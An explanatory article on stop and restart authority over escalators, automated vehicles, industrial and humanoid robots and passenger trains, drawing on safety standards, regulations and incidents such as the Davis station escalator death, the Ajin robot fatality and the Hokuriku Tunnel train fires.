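# Who may stop an autonomous vehicle, robot, train or aircraft while it is running

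## What a stop control does and who can hold one

A stop control is a device or signal that brings a running machine to a halt. Escalators, factory robots, trains and robotaxis (taxis that drive themselves) have them. An aircraft cannot halt in mid-air, but it may have a control for ending the flight early. Removing the human operator leaves open who may use the control, whether the machine may delay or reject a stop command, and who may restart it. Engineers settle some of these questions when they design the machine, and laws and operating rules settle more. Much also depends on what the people nearby actually do.

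An escalator has about the simplest arrangement possible, a red button at the top and bottom that anyone may press. Even this arrangement can fail. On February 27, 2026, at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator and his clothing caught in the machinery. According to the legal scholar Oren Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), he fell shortly before 5 a.m. and a transit employee shut the escalator down at 5:21. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that about a dozen people walked past in the meantime and that roughly 18 minutes went by before a passer-by called 911. First responders found McCluskey with his throat constricted, and he died ten days later.

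This was a missed stop because the machine kept going when someone should have stopped it. The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, says any member of the public may press the button in an emergency, and the button was marked. Perez notes that two people pulled at the man briefly and then moved on. Their behaviour suggests that a person can want to help and still not think of stopping the machine.

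Other bystanders have been quicker. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes an entrapment that June in which passers-by pressed the emergency stop and the trapped person was unhurt. After McCluskey's death, the MBTA ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. On July 31, the same escalator at Davis caught a woman's clothing. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person ahead of her hit the stop. Perez said this took about two minutes, and the woman escaped with a hand injury. The campaign may have helped, but one case before it and one after are too few to show that, and the woman had somebody right in front of her.

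Washington's transit authority (WMATA) once kept its escalator stop buttons unpublicised because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall, according to Perez, who draws on a 1989 *Washington Post* report. The authority ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. WMATA's later *Elevators and Escalators* advises riders to push the button in an emergency. Pushing it sounds an alarm, and signs on the escalator warn against misuse.

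The officials feared needless stops, in which the machine halts when carrying on would have been safer. They had some reason to, because an emergency stop on an escalator takes effect immediately and can throw people off balance. For ordinary halts, Washington's escalators had a "glide stop" that brought the steps gently to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). Some people also stop escalators as a prank. LA Metro (2008) quoted a maintenance worker who had watched on security cameras as children shut down every escalator in a station. Whether a stop is needless depends on safety, whatever the motive. A frightened rider may make a needless stop after misreading a harmless noise, while a prankster makes a good one if someone happens to be trapped at the time.

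A conspicuous stop button reduces missed stops but invites needless ones. One way to discourage needless stops is to penalise them, and London's railway byelaws set a fine for activating an emergency system "without reasonable cause", wording that seems to spare an honest mistake. But when anyone can press the button, it is hard to find out who did. Perez cites a 1997 Maryland case, *Holzhauer v. Saks*, in which the court declined to presume that the escalator's operator was to blame. On an escalator, the case for a well-marked button that anyone can press is still clear enough, because a needless stop can injure someone but a missed one can leave a man strangling for twenty minutes.

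### Four powers that the word "stop" runs together

Other machines can be dangerous to stop abruptly. A refinery or chemical plant holds material under heat and pressure, and suddenly cutting the power can cause the release that the stop was meant to prevent. California's refinery rules, which the state tightened after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, therefore separate two powers that everyday speech would describe as being able to "stop the plant". As Perez describes the rules, any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

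The employee can make a stop request, which lets the machine or an operator determine when and where the stop happens. The operator can give a stop command, which starts the stop at once and needs no one else's consent. The escalator button gives a stop command. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, similarly describes a function that a single human action triggers and that overrides all other functions. A command need not bring the machine to rest instantly, since a heavy machine takes time to slow and a plant has to shut down in sequence, but nobody gets to reconsider the decision to stop.

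A third power belongs to whoever receives a request to stop and may delay or refuse it. A vehicle that takes a few more seconds to clear a junction before pulling over has still honoured the request, but driving on to its destination would be a refusal. A long enough delay amounts to a refusal, so a rule that permits delay without setting a limit effectively permits refusal too. The person pressing a red button may not know that this power exists, because the button looks the same whether it cuts the power supply or sends a request that a computer can delay or refuse.

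The last is restart authority, the power to set a stopped machine moving again, which may belong to someone other than the person who stopped it. The children in Los Angeles could halt a whole station's escalators, and two maintenance workers then had to spend time and money restarting them. Separating the two powers protects people, because whoever presses a stop button may not know whether somebody's coat is still caught in the steps, and an impatient rider might otherwise restart the escalator before anyone has checked. But if anyone can stop a machine in a second and only a few people can restart it, a handful of mistaken stops can keep it out of service for a long time.

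### The possible holders

Any of these powers may belong to several people at once, or to no person. There are six main candidates for holding them when a machine carries passengers or works among the public.

- The occupant is inside or on the machine and may be the first to notice smoke, a medical emergency or a wrong turn. Occupants also include children and people who are asleep or drunk, and few of them know how the machine works.
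- An attendant is an employee aboard an automated vehicle who can intervene but does not normally drive. Attendants can have training, though long uneventful shifts may dull their attention.
- A remote operator watches from elsewhere through cameras and a data link, and can do little if the link fails. Much of this work is remote assistance, meaning advice or permission sent to a vehicle that goes on driving itself.
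- Bystanders can see what a machine is doing to someone outside it. At Davis they were the only people in a position to help for most of those twenty minutes.
- Police, firefighters and ambulance crews often have legal authority over everyone at an emergency scene. Whether a driverless vehicle gives them any practical way to use it is another question.
- The machine can stop itself. An escalator may shut down when the combs at its top or bottom sense a caught shoe, or when somebody kicks its side plate, as LA Metro explains.

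A machine can also fail to stop itself when it should. The escalator at Davis kept running with a man's clothing caught in it, so any sensors it had did not stop it, and the stop button was the only protection left. Staff can respond quickly, but not always. *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026), from Washington's rail safety commission (WMSC), records that a station manager shut down the escalators about 57 seconds after a rider with a pushcart fell backwards. The manager had to notice the fall and reach a control, while a rider standing at the button might have stopped the escalator in five seconds.

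Perez describes the design of any stop along four dimensions. "Technical affordances" are the stops the machinery makes possible, including the harm a stop may itself do. "Interruption authority" is who may stop what, and under which conditions. "Epistemic triggers" are the evidence that justifies stopping, and "epistemic standing" is whose knowledge counts. An escalator is simple in all four respects: a button halts it, anyone may press the button, the hazard is visible, and a layperson's judgement is enough. In a process plant, an abrupt stop is dangerous, and qualified people hold both the authority and the relevant knowledge. Perez argues that the law has neglected the conditions for resuming, but does not make restarting a separate dimension. Restarting deserves separate attention here because the person with the best evidence for a stop often can't tell when the danger has passed.

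### Stopping in place and stopping somewhere safe

Stopping a moving vehicle, unlike stopping an escalator, requires choosing where to stop. The vehicles discussed here use an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do the whole driving task within set conditions, which can include the weather, the time of day and a particular area. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of such systems in the European Union, includes steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres in that task, but not choosing the destination.

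When the vehicle reaches the edge of those conditions, or a failure prevents the ADS from driving, the system must bring it to a minimal risk condition, which the regulation defines as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". Driving to that state is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation but kept both definitions. The terms may still change elsewhere. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted a global regulation on automated driving systems, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a drafting change to it that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

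The definition requires the vehicle to be stable and stopped, with less risk of a crash, but does not specify where it should stop. A separate clause of the European Commission regulation requires it to stop "in the safest possible place", taking account of traffic and the road. The clause also sets a target of braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared unless there is a severe failure. At that rate, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h stops in about three and a half seconds and 24 metres. Finding a lay-by or a clear stretch of kerb may take much longer, but stopping in the lane may leave passengers in the path of traffic.

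Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, argue that using a stop as the fallback assumes the surroundings can adapt to a stationary vehicle. They collect incidents in which the surroundings could not. In 2023 around ten robotaxis stopped at the same moment in the travel lanes of San Francisco's North Beach, a district of narrow streets, and could not move out of the way. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over, as their designers intended, but still partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. The incidents come from news reports, a hearing and public records, so they don't show how often such stops go wrong, but they do show that a vehicle can carry out its fallback without a collision and still leave a hazard.

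Stopping for the storm may well have been right, but the cars in Austin stopped in the wrong place, so neither "missed" nor "needless" quite describes what they did. The stopping place also matters to the choice between a request and a command. A passenger who commands an immediate stop also unintentionally determines roughly where the vehicle will end up. A request lets the ADS look for a better place, but the vehicle keeps moving while something may be wrong inside it.

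The European Commission regulation requires that occupants have a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre and, once the vehicle is at a standstill, a way to get out. If the vehicle has stopped in a bad place, an on-board operator, the regulation's equivalent of an attendant, may ask it to move at up to 6 km/h to a better spot nearby. A remote operator may do the same if it is safe. The ADS, not the operator, controls the vehicle throughout.

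Restarting is more restricted. The vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after the ADS's own checks, an on-board operator, a remote operator, or some combination of these has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. Passengers cannot give this confirmation, so a rider who asks for a stop because of a burning smell, then realises it came from a lorry in the next lane, cannot restart the vehicle under this rule.

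## Factory robots, which anyone may stop and few may restart

Factories separated the power to stop a robot from the power to restart it long before robotaxis existed. A typical industrial robot is a jointed arm that welds, paints or moves parts, bolted to the floor inside a fenced enclosure called a cell. Anyone who can reach a red button may stop it, but restarting it requires someone at a particular panel to complete several steps in the right order.

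The main international standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reissued in 2025. The first part, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, covers the robot itself, and the second covers the finished cell. Both parts build on ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, and IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines.

ISO 10218 applies only in workplaces that admit working adults and keep the public out, and some of the safety equipment reflects this. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a set of workplace rules, requires pressure-sensitive safety mats to detect 30 kg, so a mat that barely met the rule could miss a small child. Much of what follows works because employers can choose and train the people near the robot, while the operator of an escalator or a robotaxi can't.

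### What each kind of stop does to the motors

IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories, according to what happens to the power that drives the motors.

- A category 0 stop cuts motor power immediately. On most robot arms, spring-loaded brakes then clamp the joints, but the controller is no longer steering, so the arm may leave its programmed path as it comes to rest.
- A category 1 stop uses the motors to slow the arm under control, then cuts the power once it is still.
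- A category 2 stop also slows the arm under control but leaves the power on, and the motors hold the arm in place.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, both of which leave the motors without power. Category 0 is safer if the controller has failed. Category 1 is gentler on the gearbox and on whatever the arm is carrying, but it needs the motors and their electronics to work for a moment longer. Category 2 isn't allowed for an emergency stop because a robot holding still under power could move again if its control system malfunctioned.

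The other main kind of stop is the protective stop, which is triggered by a sensor such as a switch on the cell's gate, a mat on the floor or a curtain of light beams across an opening. A protective stop may be category 2, provided that a separate safety function monitors the stationary arm and cuts the power if it moves. This lets an operator step in, load a part and step out without waiting for the robot to power up again.

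Both kinds of stop are mandatory, but they don't have to be equally reliable. According to machinery-safety company IBF Solutions' summary of the 2025 edition, the emergency stop must by default meet performance level c, and the protective stop must meet the stricter level d. Level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, while level c allows up to three. The stricter level makes sense for the protective stop because workers may open the gate dozens of times in a shift and walk in assuming that the robot has stopped. They press the red emergency button only when something else has already gone wrong. Microsoft also requires the emergency stop to be independent of the protective stop, so that a fault in one should leave the other working.

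### Working beside a live robot

In some jobs, a person works inside the cell while the robot has power. The most common is teaching the robot a new task, which a programmer does with a portable control unit called a teach pendant. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) warns in its technical manual that the programmer of a large and complex system could activate the wrong function, possibly while within the robot's reach.

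To work this way, the programmer first turns a mode key from automatic to manual. This suspends the gate's protective stop, which would otherwise make the job impossible, and other protections take its place. One is a speed limit of 250 mm per second, according to IBF Solutions' summary. If a person takes one second to react, the arm can move up to 25 cm before it begins to stop.

The pendant also has an enabling switch with three positions. The robot can move only while the programmer holds the switch in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot. Engineers added the third position because a frightened person may either drop what they are holding or clench it. After a hard squeeze, the programmer has to release the switch completely and press it to the middle again before the robot can move. The switch only permits movement, and the programmer uses a separate control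 to move the robot.

Unlike most stop controls, the enabling switch works without anyone deciding to stop the robot. The robot will stop if the programmer faints, or if the programmer panics, even without recognising the danger. Some of these stops will be needless, but at low speed, with one trained person in the cell, a needless stop delays the work by a few seconds.

The single-point-of-control rule allows only one station at a time to start the robot. While the pendant has control, nobody can use the panel outside to start the robot or take control back. The rule applies only to starting, and every emergency stop button works no matter which station has control. ISO (2025) also includes a clause on local and remote control in the part of the standard on finished cells. This matters where a supplier's engineer can connect to the robot from another city and cannot see who is standing beside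 it.

Once pressed, an emergency stop button stays down until someone releases it by hand, usually by twisting it. Under ISO 13850, releasing the button may make a restart possible but must not start the machine. Restarting requires a second, deliberate action, because the person releasing the button may not know whether anyone else is in the way. If two people have pressed different buttons, no one can restart the robot until both have been released.

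### A technician inside and a colleague at the panel

Suppose a welding robot keeps stopping because of a faulty gripper. A technician goes into the cell to fix it while a colleague stands at the control panel outside. If they do everything properly, authority over the robot shifts between them as follows.

| Moment | Who can stop the robot | Who can set it moving |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is welding and the gate is shut | Either person, at an emergency stop button; the gate switch, if someone opens the gate | It is already moving |
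| The technician opens the gate, which triggers a protective stop | The robot is already still, and the emergency stops remain live | Nobody, while the gate is open in automatic mode |
| The technician turns the key to manual and goes in with the pendant to watch the gripper move | The technician, by releasing or clenching the enabling switch; either person, at an emergency stop button | Only the technician, at reduced speed |
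| The technician shuts off the power and padlocks the switch before replacing a part | There is no powered motion to stop | Nobody, until the technician removes the padlock |
| The technician comes out, removes the padlock, shuts the gate and turns the key back to automatic | Either person, at an emergency stop button; the gate switch | The colleague, by pressing reset and then start |

Now suppose the technician means to be inside for only ten seconds and skips the key, the pendant and the padlock. The gate swings shut. The colleague turns round, sees a closed gate and a stopped robot, and presses reset and then start. The colleague is authorised to restart the robot but doesn't know that the technician is inside. The robot starts moving with the technician next to it, although the gate switch, the reset and the start button have all worked as designed.

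Part 2 of ISO 10218 has clauses on preventing people from being trapped inside the cell and on guarding against an unexpected restart. One common measure is to put the reset button where its user can see the whole cell and nobody inside can reach it. Another is to have anyone who enters carry a key without which the robot won't start. Floor scanners can also detect someone the person at the reset button has overlooked.

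A clear view of the person inside a machine isn't always enough to make a restart safe. *Sofidel America*, a decision by OSHRC, the US commission that hears disputes over workplace safety citations, describes an employee working inside a rewinder, a machine that winds paper onto cardboard rolls. Without his knowledge, a second employee went to the control panel outside to help. The second employee testified that he could see his colleague through a window and saw his hand as he threaded the paper. He had the view that a well-placed reset button is meant to provide, but he reset the machine without his colleague's agreement once the cardboard core was out. Sofidel later contested two lockout violations in a federal appeals court, in *Sofidel America v. OSHRC*.

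### Locking out the power

The padlock in the table deals with this problem by giving restart authority to the person in danger. In this procedure, called lockout, a worker disconnects the machine from its energy supply, locks the disconnecting switch with a personal padlock, releases any stored energy, and then tries to start the machine to check that it won't start. Each person who goes in adds a lock and keeps the key, so the machine can't start until everyone has come out and removed their locks.

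A stop button halts the machine but leaves the energy supply connected, and anyone at the panel can reset the stop in good faith. For this reason, the US lockout rule does not count push buttons or selector switches as devices that isolate energy.

Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, had worked for about three months at Ajin USA, a car-parts maker in Cusseta, Alabama, according to Business Insurance's *Auto parts maker must pay more than $1M in worker’s death* (2023). On June 18, 2016, the assembly line stopped, and she and three co-workers entered a robotic station to clear a sensor fault, according to the Department of Labor (2016). They had not locked out the power. One of the machines started up, and a robotic arm struck her. She died the next day.

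The line had already stopped, and the danger came from its restart. Nobody in the cell had followed the lockout procedure that would have prevented it. The Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* shows that the problem extended beyond one new employee. In the 15 minutes before Elsea's injury, workers entered cells without lockout at least five times in front of their supervisors, who did not intervene. On two other occasions, the supervisors went in without lockout themselves. Ajin had written lockout procedures but had known for at least two years that supervisors weren't enforcing them effectively.

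Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful violation of the lockout rule. In 2020 a federal court ordered it to pay a $500,000 fine, the legal maximum, and $1 million to Elsea's estate. OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023) reports further civil penalties, but Business Insurance puts the amount upheld at $1,072,498. An OSHA official said the company "took shortcuts to minimize downtime and maintain production".

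If locking and unlocking had taken two minutes each time, five entries in a quarter of an hour would have added ten minutes of waiting. That delay would explain the pressure to skip the procedure, though it doesn't excuse anyone. It suggests that a rule that makes every small fault slow to fix needs constant enforcement, which Ajin's supervisors weren't providing.

Emergency stops still matter when lockout fails. The Washington Times (2023) reported that a robot at a Tesla factory pinned an engineer in 2021 while his team was updating the software on three robots. All three were supposed to be off, but one was still on. Other workers ran over and pressed the emergency stop, and the engineer got free, then lost his balance and fell down a metal chute. A padlock on that robot's power supply would have protected him without anyone having to notice the danger and reach a button.

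### Making a stop cheaper to use

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people tend to avoid an emergency stop and let the process run because stopping may cause an expensive interruption and a slow restart. They may also improvise an unapproved workaround.

Herrmann proposes a third option between shutting a system down and leaving it alone, which he calls intervention. An intervention button would pause the automation for a preset time while the system stayed active in the background. The system would then resume and signal that it had, or the person could end the pause early with the same button. His example is a lorry's brake assistant, which can brake unnecessarily when a car merges closely in front. Some drivers switch the assistant off to avoid this and then forget to switch it back on. With an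 intervention button, the assistant would resume by itself.

Restarting on a timer suits the lorry, where the main danger is that a safety system stays off. It is less suitable for a robot cell, where the danger is that the robot comes back on, because the timer can run out while the technician's arm is still in the machine. Another of Herrmann's examples transfers better. A driver pauses a self-parking car because a group of small children is approaching, and the car resumes once they have passed. Similarly, in some cells that people and robots share, the robot already has the authority to restart itself when sensors show that the person has left.

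Herrmann would also let designers build systems that can end an intervention that might lead to danger. That could be sensible for a brake assistant, but in a factory it would let the robot override a person's pause, which the rules on reset and restart exist to prevent. An intervention button for minor troubles could therefore sit beside the red button, but it couldn't replace that button or the padlock.

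It is hard to say how often workers hold back from pressing an emergency stop. Herrmann offers no measurements, and he developed his scheme by analysis without testing it on users. The Ajin case gives his argument some support, since people there skipped a safeguard that slowed production, but that safeguard was lockout, not the emergency stop. His suggestion that systems should record interventions seems useful either way. He argues that when people keep interrupting a machine for the same reason, someone should change the machine. Such a record would show patterns like repeated trips into a cell to clear sensor faults.

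A stop also causes less disruption if it halts fewer machines. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) describes a parcel depot where driverless delivery vans move between loading, washing and charging stations. Sensors around the depot track everything that moves, and a central computer sends each van its path. Workers on foot would have physical buttons that stop every vehicle within 10 metres. An operator watching a dashboard could stop any van in the depot, and each van would also brake for obstacles that its own sensors detected.

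A worker who presses one of these buttons stops only a few vans and leaves the rest of the depot running, so the worker has less reason to hesitate. But the worker has to be right about where the danger is. The design allows speeds of up to 15 mph (about 24 km/h), at which a van covers 10 metres in a second and a half. A van 12 metres away and heading for the worker would be outside the circle when the worker pressed the button. Even a van inside it might not stop in time, because Pandey and colleagues put the stopping distance above 10 metres for vehicles travelling faster than 10 mph.

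The same distance causes a problem elsewhere in the design. A van must stop if it loses contact with the central computer for more than three seconds. Pandey and colleagues justify this limit by saying that a van at 15 mph travels 10 metres in that time, which is as far as its sensors reach. It actually travels about 20 metres. The van's obstacle detection would still be working, but the margin is half what they intended.

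They recommend starting with slow vehicles in areas that restrict access on foot, which would avoid most of these problems. In their analysis, the emergency stop needs only ordinary quality control there, but with faster vehicles and people walking freely, it needs the second-highest of the car industry's four safety grades. Their requirements let workers and the operator stop vans but don't specify who may restart them after someone presses a button. It would make sense to require both to agree, since the worker can see the nearby vans up close and the operator can see the rest of the depot.

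### Robots that fall when the power goes

Cutting the power is a safe way to end a stop for a robot arm, because its brakes hold it up, but it isn't safe for every machine. In *Secretary, U.S. Department of v. Action Electric Company* (2017), a federal appeals court described a technician who began to remove the energy from a set of counterweights as part of a lockout. The technician couldn't see the contractors working on the equipment. One counterweight fell and killed a man named Lanier.

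A walking robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so if it loses power in mid-stride it may topple onto whoever is nearby. A category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, could therefore cause the injury it was meant to prevent. In a category 1 stop, the robot could crouch or sit down before the power went off, but only if its balance system still worked, and a fault in that system may be the reason for the stop. A category 2 stop would leave the robot standing under power, making small movements to keep its balance. That might be best for someone standing beside it, but ISO 13850 does not accept a category 2 stop as an emergency stop.

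A reasonable compromise might be a controlled crouch with a time limit, after which the power goes off even if the robot hasn't finished. Some ordinary category 1 stops already have such a limit. A crouch would still be wrong in some cases, such as when the robot has pinned someone beneath it and crouching would put more weight on them. A bystander with a second to act can't be expected to choose between three kinds of stop, so the manufacturer has to make most of that choice in advance.

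Manufacturers have little official guidance on robots that need active control to stay balanced. IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without such control. ISO is drafting a standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. In the original proposal, ISO noted that these robots were already in use at industrial sites, although no ISO safety standard for them existed or was in development. The draft covers robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", including two-legged and four-legged robots and ones that balance on wheels.

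By June 2026 the standard was a committee draft, an early stage at which the committee's members comment on the text. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a parts supplier that is helping to draft the standard. That would mean publication around the middle of 2028. The standard will apply only to industrial sites that exclude or restrict the public. A second part, on installing the robots in workplaces, is still to come.

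For now, companies decide for themselves how a humanoid robot should stop, and a California lawsuit disputes one company's decisions. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid-robot maker Figure AI, sued the company on November 21, 2025. He says that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. According to the law firm DDG, one of his written recommendations was to maintain a certified emergency stop. Kalil's blog post on the complaint, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, reports Gruendel's allegations that Figure dropped the emergency-stop certification and that employees stood close to the robots without reliable stop controls.

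According to MEXC, a Figure spokesperson said that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, called his claims "falsehoods" and promised to contest them in court. The allegations about the emergency stop come from one side of an employment dispute, so they are weak evidence of how Figure's robots behave. With ISO 25785-1 unfinished, certification would also have been limited. An assessor could check that pressing the button reliably cut the power, but had no ISO standard for how a humanoid should come down afterwards.

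## The passenger alarm on trains and the driver's power to delay it

When a factory robot stops inside its cell, the people around it can usually walk away, but a train may stop in a tunnel or on a bridge with several hundred people aboard and another train following. Passengers are often the first to notice smoke or a person caught in a door, while the driver knows better where the train can safely stop. Railways have spent more than 150 years working out how to divide the decision to stop between passengers and drivers.

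According to Perez, an act of 1868 first required British trains to have a way for passengers to communicate with the crew, but not a passenger brake. By 1933, carriages had a handle that passengers could pull to stop the train, with a label warning of a £5 penalty for improper use.

On a train with compressed-air brakes, a passenger alarm handle can work by opening a valve in a pipe that runs the length of the train. Air pressure in the pipe holds the brakes off, so when the air escapes, the brakes come on. They also come on if a coupling breaks and the pipe parts. A passenger who pulls the handle therefore gives a stop command, usually without being able to see what lies ahead.

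### Ten seconds for the driver

Under the current European rule, passengers' power over a train depends on where the train is. The rule is part of the technical specification for locomotives and passenger rolling stock, which trains must meet to run across the European Union's network (EUR-Lex, 2025). Every compartment, entrance vestibule and separate passenger area must have a clearly visible alarm, except toilets and the gangways between carriages. Passengers cannot cancel the alarm once they have set it off.

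If the train is standing at a platform or leaving one, the alarm applies the brakes directly. The driver can cancel the braking only after the train has stopped. A train counts as leaving from when its doors lock until part of it has cleared the platform.

An immediate stop makes sense there because the train is moving slowly, people can get off once it stops, and a coat caught in a door could drag its owner along the platform within seconds. The specification requires designers to assume that an alarm failure at this point could directly kill or severely injure someone.

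Away from platforms, the driver has about ten seconds to respond to a passenger alarm, such as one set off by a passenger who smells burning on a train travelling at 200 km/h.

| Time since the alarm | If the driver responds | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A light and a sound come on in the cab, and the train keeps its speed | The same |
| 4 seconds, after 220 metres | The driver presses a control to acknowledge the alarm; the sound stops, and a sign at the alarm tells the passenger that the driver knows | The sound continues |
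| 9 to 11 seconds, after 500 to 610 metres | The train carries on while the driver chooses where to stop | The brakes come on automatically |
| Afterwards | The driver may run on to a station or out of a tunnel | The train stops, unless the driver wakes up to the alarm and overrides the braking |

The specification allows a high-speed train 1,500 metres for an emergency stop from 200 km/h, so a train whose driver ignored the alarm would stop after about 2.1 km. The distance might be longer, because the automatic braking only has to be service braking, which drivers use for ordinary stops.

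The passenger alarm is a stop command at a platform, but elsewhere it is a stop request that becomes a command if the driver doesn't answer. The train therefore stops if the driver has collapsed, much as a robot stops when a programmer faints and lets go of the enabling switch. BSI's *Railway applications passenger alarm system*, the British edition of a related European standard, has the same aims.

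After acknowledging the alarm, the driver has no further deadline and can in effect refuse to stop, for instance by deciding the alarm was false and continuing to the next scheduled station. The driver may also override the automatic braking at any time.

When the driver acknowledges a first alarm, the system automatically acknowledges any later ones until the crew has reset them all. This prevents frightened passengers from forcing a stop by pulling one handle after another. But on a long train, a child might set off an alarm in carriage two before a real fire starts in carriage nine. The second alarm wouldn't start another ten-second countdown, and the person who raised it would see an acknowledgement even if the driver still thought the trouble was a child in carriage two.

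Staff can switch the alarm system off, for instance after a fault. The cab must then show a permanent warning, and pulling an alarm applies the brakes directly, as it did on older systems, instead of sending the driver a request. The crew has its own emergency brake controls. In the United States, APTA's industry standard *Passenger Brake Alarm and Crew Emergency Brake Device* (2024) covers both these and the passenger alarms on new trains.

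### Two fires in the Hokuriku Tunnel

Tunnel fires are the main reason for letting a driver delay a stop, and two fires in the same Japanese tunnel make that reason unusually clear. The Hokuriku Tunnel, north of Tsuruga, is 13.87 km long. The state-owned Japanese National Railways (JNR), which ran the trains through it at the time, taught crews to stop a burning train at once.

JNR adopted that policy after a fire on an express killed two dining-car workers on the main line along the Pacific coast in November 1967. Yoshida's doctoral thesis on accidents under the national railway, *国有鉄道時代における鉄道事故の研究* (2016), lists emergency stopping among the measures JNR introduced after the fire. Stopping at once is probably right in the open, where passengers can climb down and walk away.

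The first Hokuriku fire broke out on December 6, 1969. At 6:18 a.m. a conductor on the sleeper express *Nihonkai* discovered it in the generator car, just behind the locomotive. About 500 people were aboard. Hisamune and Nakayama (2015), in *The study of evacuation of trains in case of fire*, reconstruct what followed minute by minute. The driver judged that stopping in the tunnel would hamper evacuation and firefighting, so he or she kept going. Other crew members held the fire back with extinguishers and moved passengers out of the two nearest carriages, one of which had begun to fill with smoke.

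At about 6:25 the train stopped 300 metres beyond the end of the tunnel. The crew uncoupled the generator car, and firefighters put out the fire by around 7 a.m. Nobody was hurt. JNR disciplined the driver for breaking the rule.

Accounts differ on how much risk the driver took. Hisamune and Nakayama put the train 4 to 5 km from the exit when the crew found the fire, while Yoshida places the fire near the exit. The longer distance fits the timings better, since a train close to the exit would hardly have needed several minutes to get out.

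Less than three years later, another driver obeyed the rule. The night express *Kitaguni* left Tsuruga at 1:04 a.m. on November 6, 1972, with about 760 passengers. Some of them noticed a fire in the dining car, the eleventh of 15 carriages, and told the conductors, who radioed the driver. At 1:13 the driver stopped the train about 5.3 km into the tunnel. The train had been traveling at 60 km/h and would have reached the far end in less than nine minutes at that speed.

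The crew couldn't put out the fire with extinguishers, so they tried to detach the burning carriage. Most of them had never uncoupled a train, and they were working in the dark on a slope. By 1:34 they had separated the last four carriages. The driver pulled the front part about 60 metres forward, with the dining car still attached, and the crew began to uncouple that too. Heat made a plastic drainage channel sag from the tunnel roof onto the overhead power line, and the electricity failed at 1:52.

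The crew telephoned to ask for the power back, but the controllers refused because they feared electrocuting people in the tunnel. Yoshida suggests that an earlier disaster had made them cautious. In 1951 a train burned at Sakuragicho station in Yokohama while the current stayed on for about five minutes, and 106 people died. JNR then installed equipment to cut the power faster. In 1972, stopping the train and cutting the current, both lessons from past fires, together trapped passengers underground.

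The fire killed 30 people (29 passengers and one crew member) and injured 714. Nakao's *Train Fire in Hokuriku Tunnel* attributes the deaths to carbon monoxide. All the dead had been in the front part of the train, which held 663 passengers but only four of the 13 railway staff. The other nine were with the 98 passengers in the rear part. No single person was in charge of the whole crew, and some of them had never met. The driver could decide when the train moved, but nobody with an overall view was deciding what should happen to the passengers.

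The sources disagree on what the rule said. According to Hisamune and Nakayama, crews had to stop wherever they were. Yoshida quotes a 1972 procedure that required them to stop a burning train immediately and to avoid tunnels and bridges as far as possible. But evidence from JNR officials at a later criminal trial showed that the railway had drilled its staff in stopping immediately. Yoshida's account is better documented, and it makes the driver's choice easier to understand, because people with seconds to decide tend to do what they have practised.

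Hisamune and Nakayama also count the punishment of the 1969 driver among the causes of the 1972 disaster. That seems plausible, since crews on the same line could easily have heard about it, but the training alone might explain what the 1972 driver did. JNR's clearer mistake was to treat a successful example of driving out of the tunnel mainly as a breach of discipline. The local fire service had urged the railway to improve its plans for fires in the tunnel, with little effect.

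After the disaster, JNR tested how long a burning train could keep running. Between 1972 and 1974 it set fire to trains standing still, moving in the open and, finally, moving through a tunnel. The fire spread backwards as the train moved. But if the ends of the carriages resisted fire and the doors and windows were shut, a train could keep running in a tunnel for about 15 minutes or more, and passengers would be safe in carriages away from the fire. At 60 km/h, a train covers 15 km in 15 minutes, slightly more than the length of the Hokuriku Tunnel.

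After investigating the 1972 fire, JNR withdrew the 1969 driver's punishment. In December 1975 the regional railway office told crews to drive a burning train out of a tunnel rather than stop or uncouple it inside.

Driving out of a tunnel works only if the train can still move. On September 21, 1987, a driver on a private railway near Osaka passed a smoking high-voltage cable in the Ikoma Tunnel and kept going to avoid stopping there. The cable fire cut the power, and the train stopped 787 metres further on. Passengers had to walk out through smoke. One died and 57 people were injured, according to Yoshida. A train going the other way also lost power but rolled downhill past the fire and got out. The first driver's choice was reasonable, but the railway still needed a plan for evacuating a train that could not get out.

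### When there is no time to check

During a fire in a carriage, the wheels and motors may keep working for a quarter of an hour. A damaged wheel can derail a train much sooner, so a driver who carries on to find a better stopping place may make things worse.

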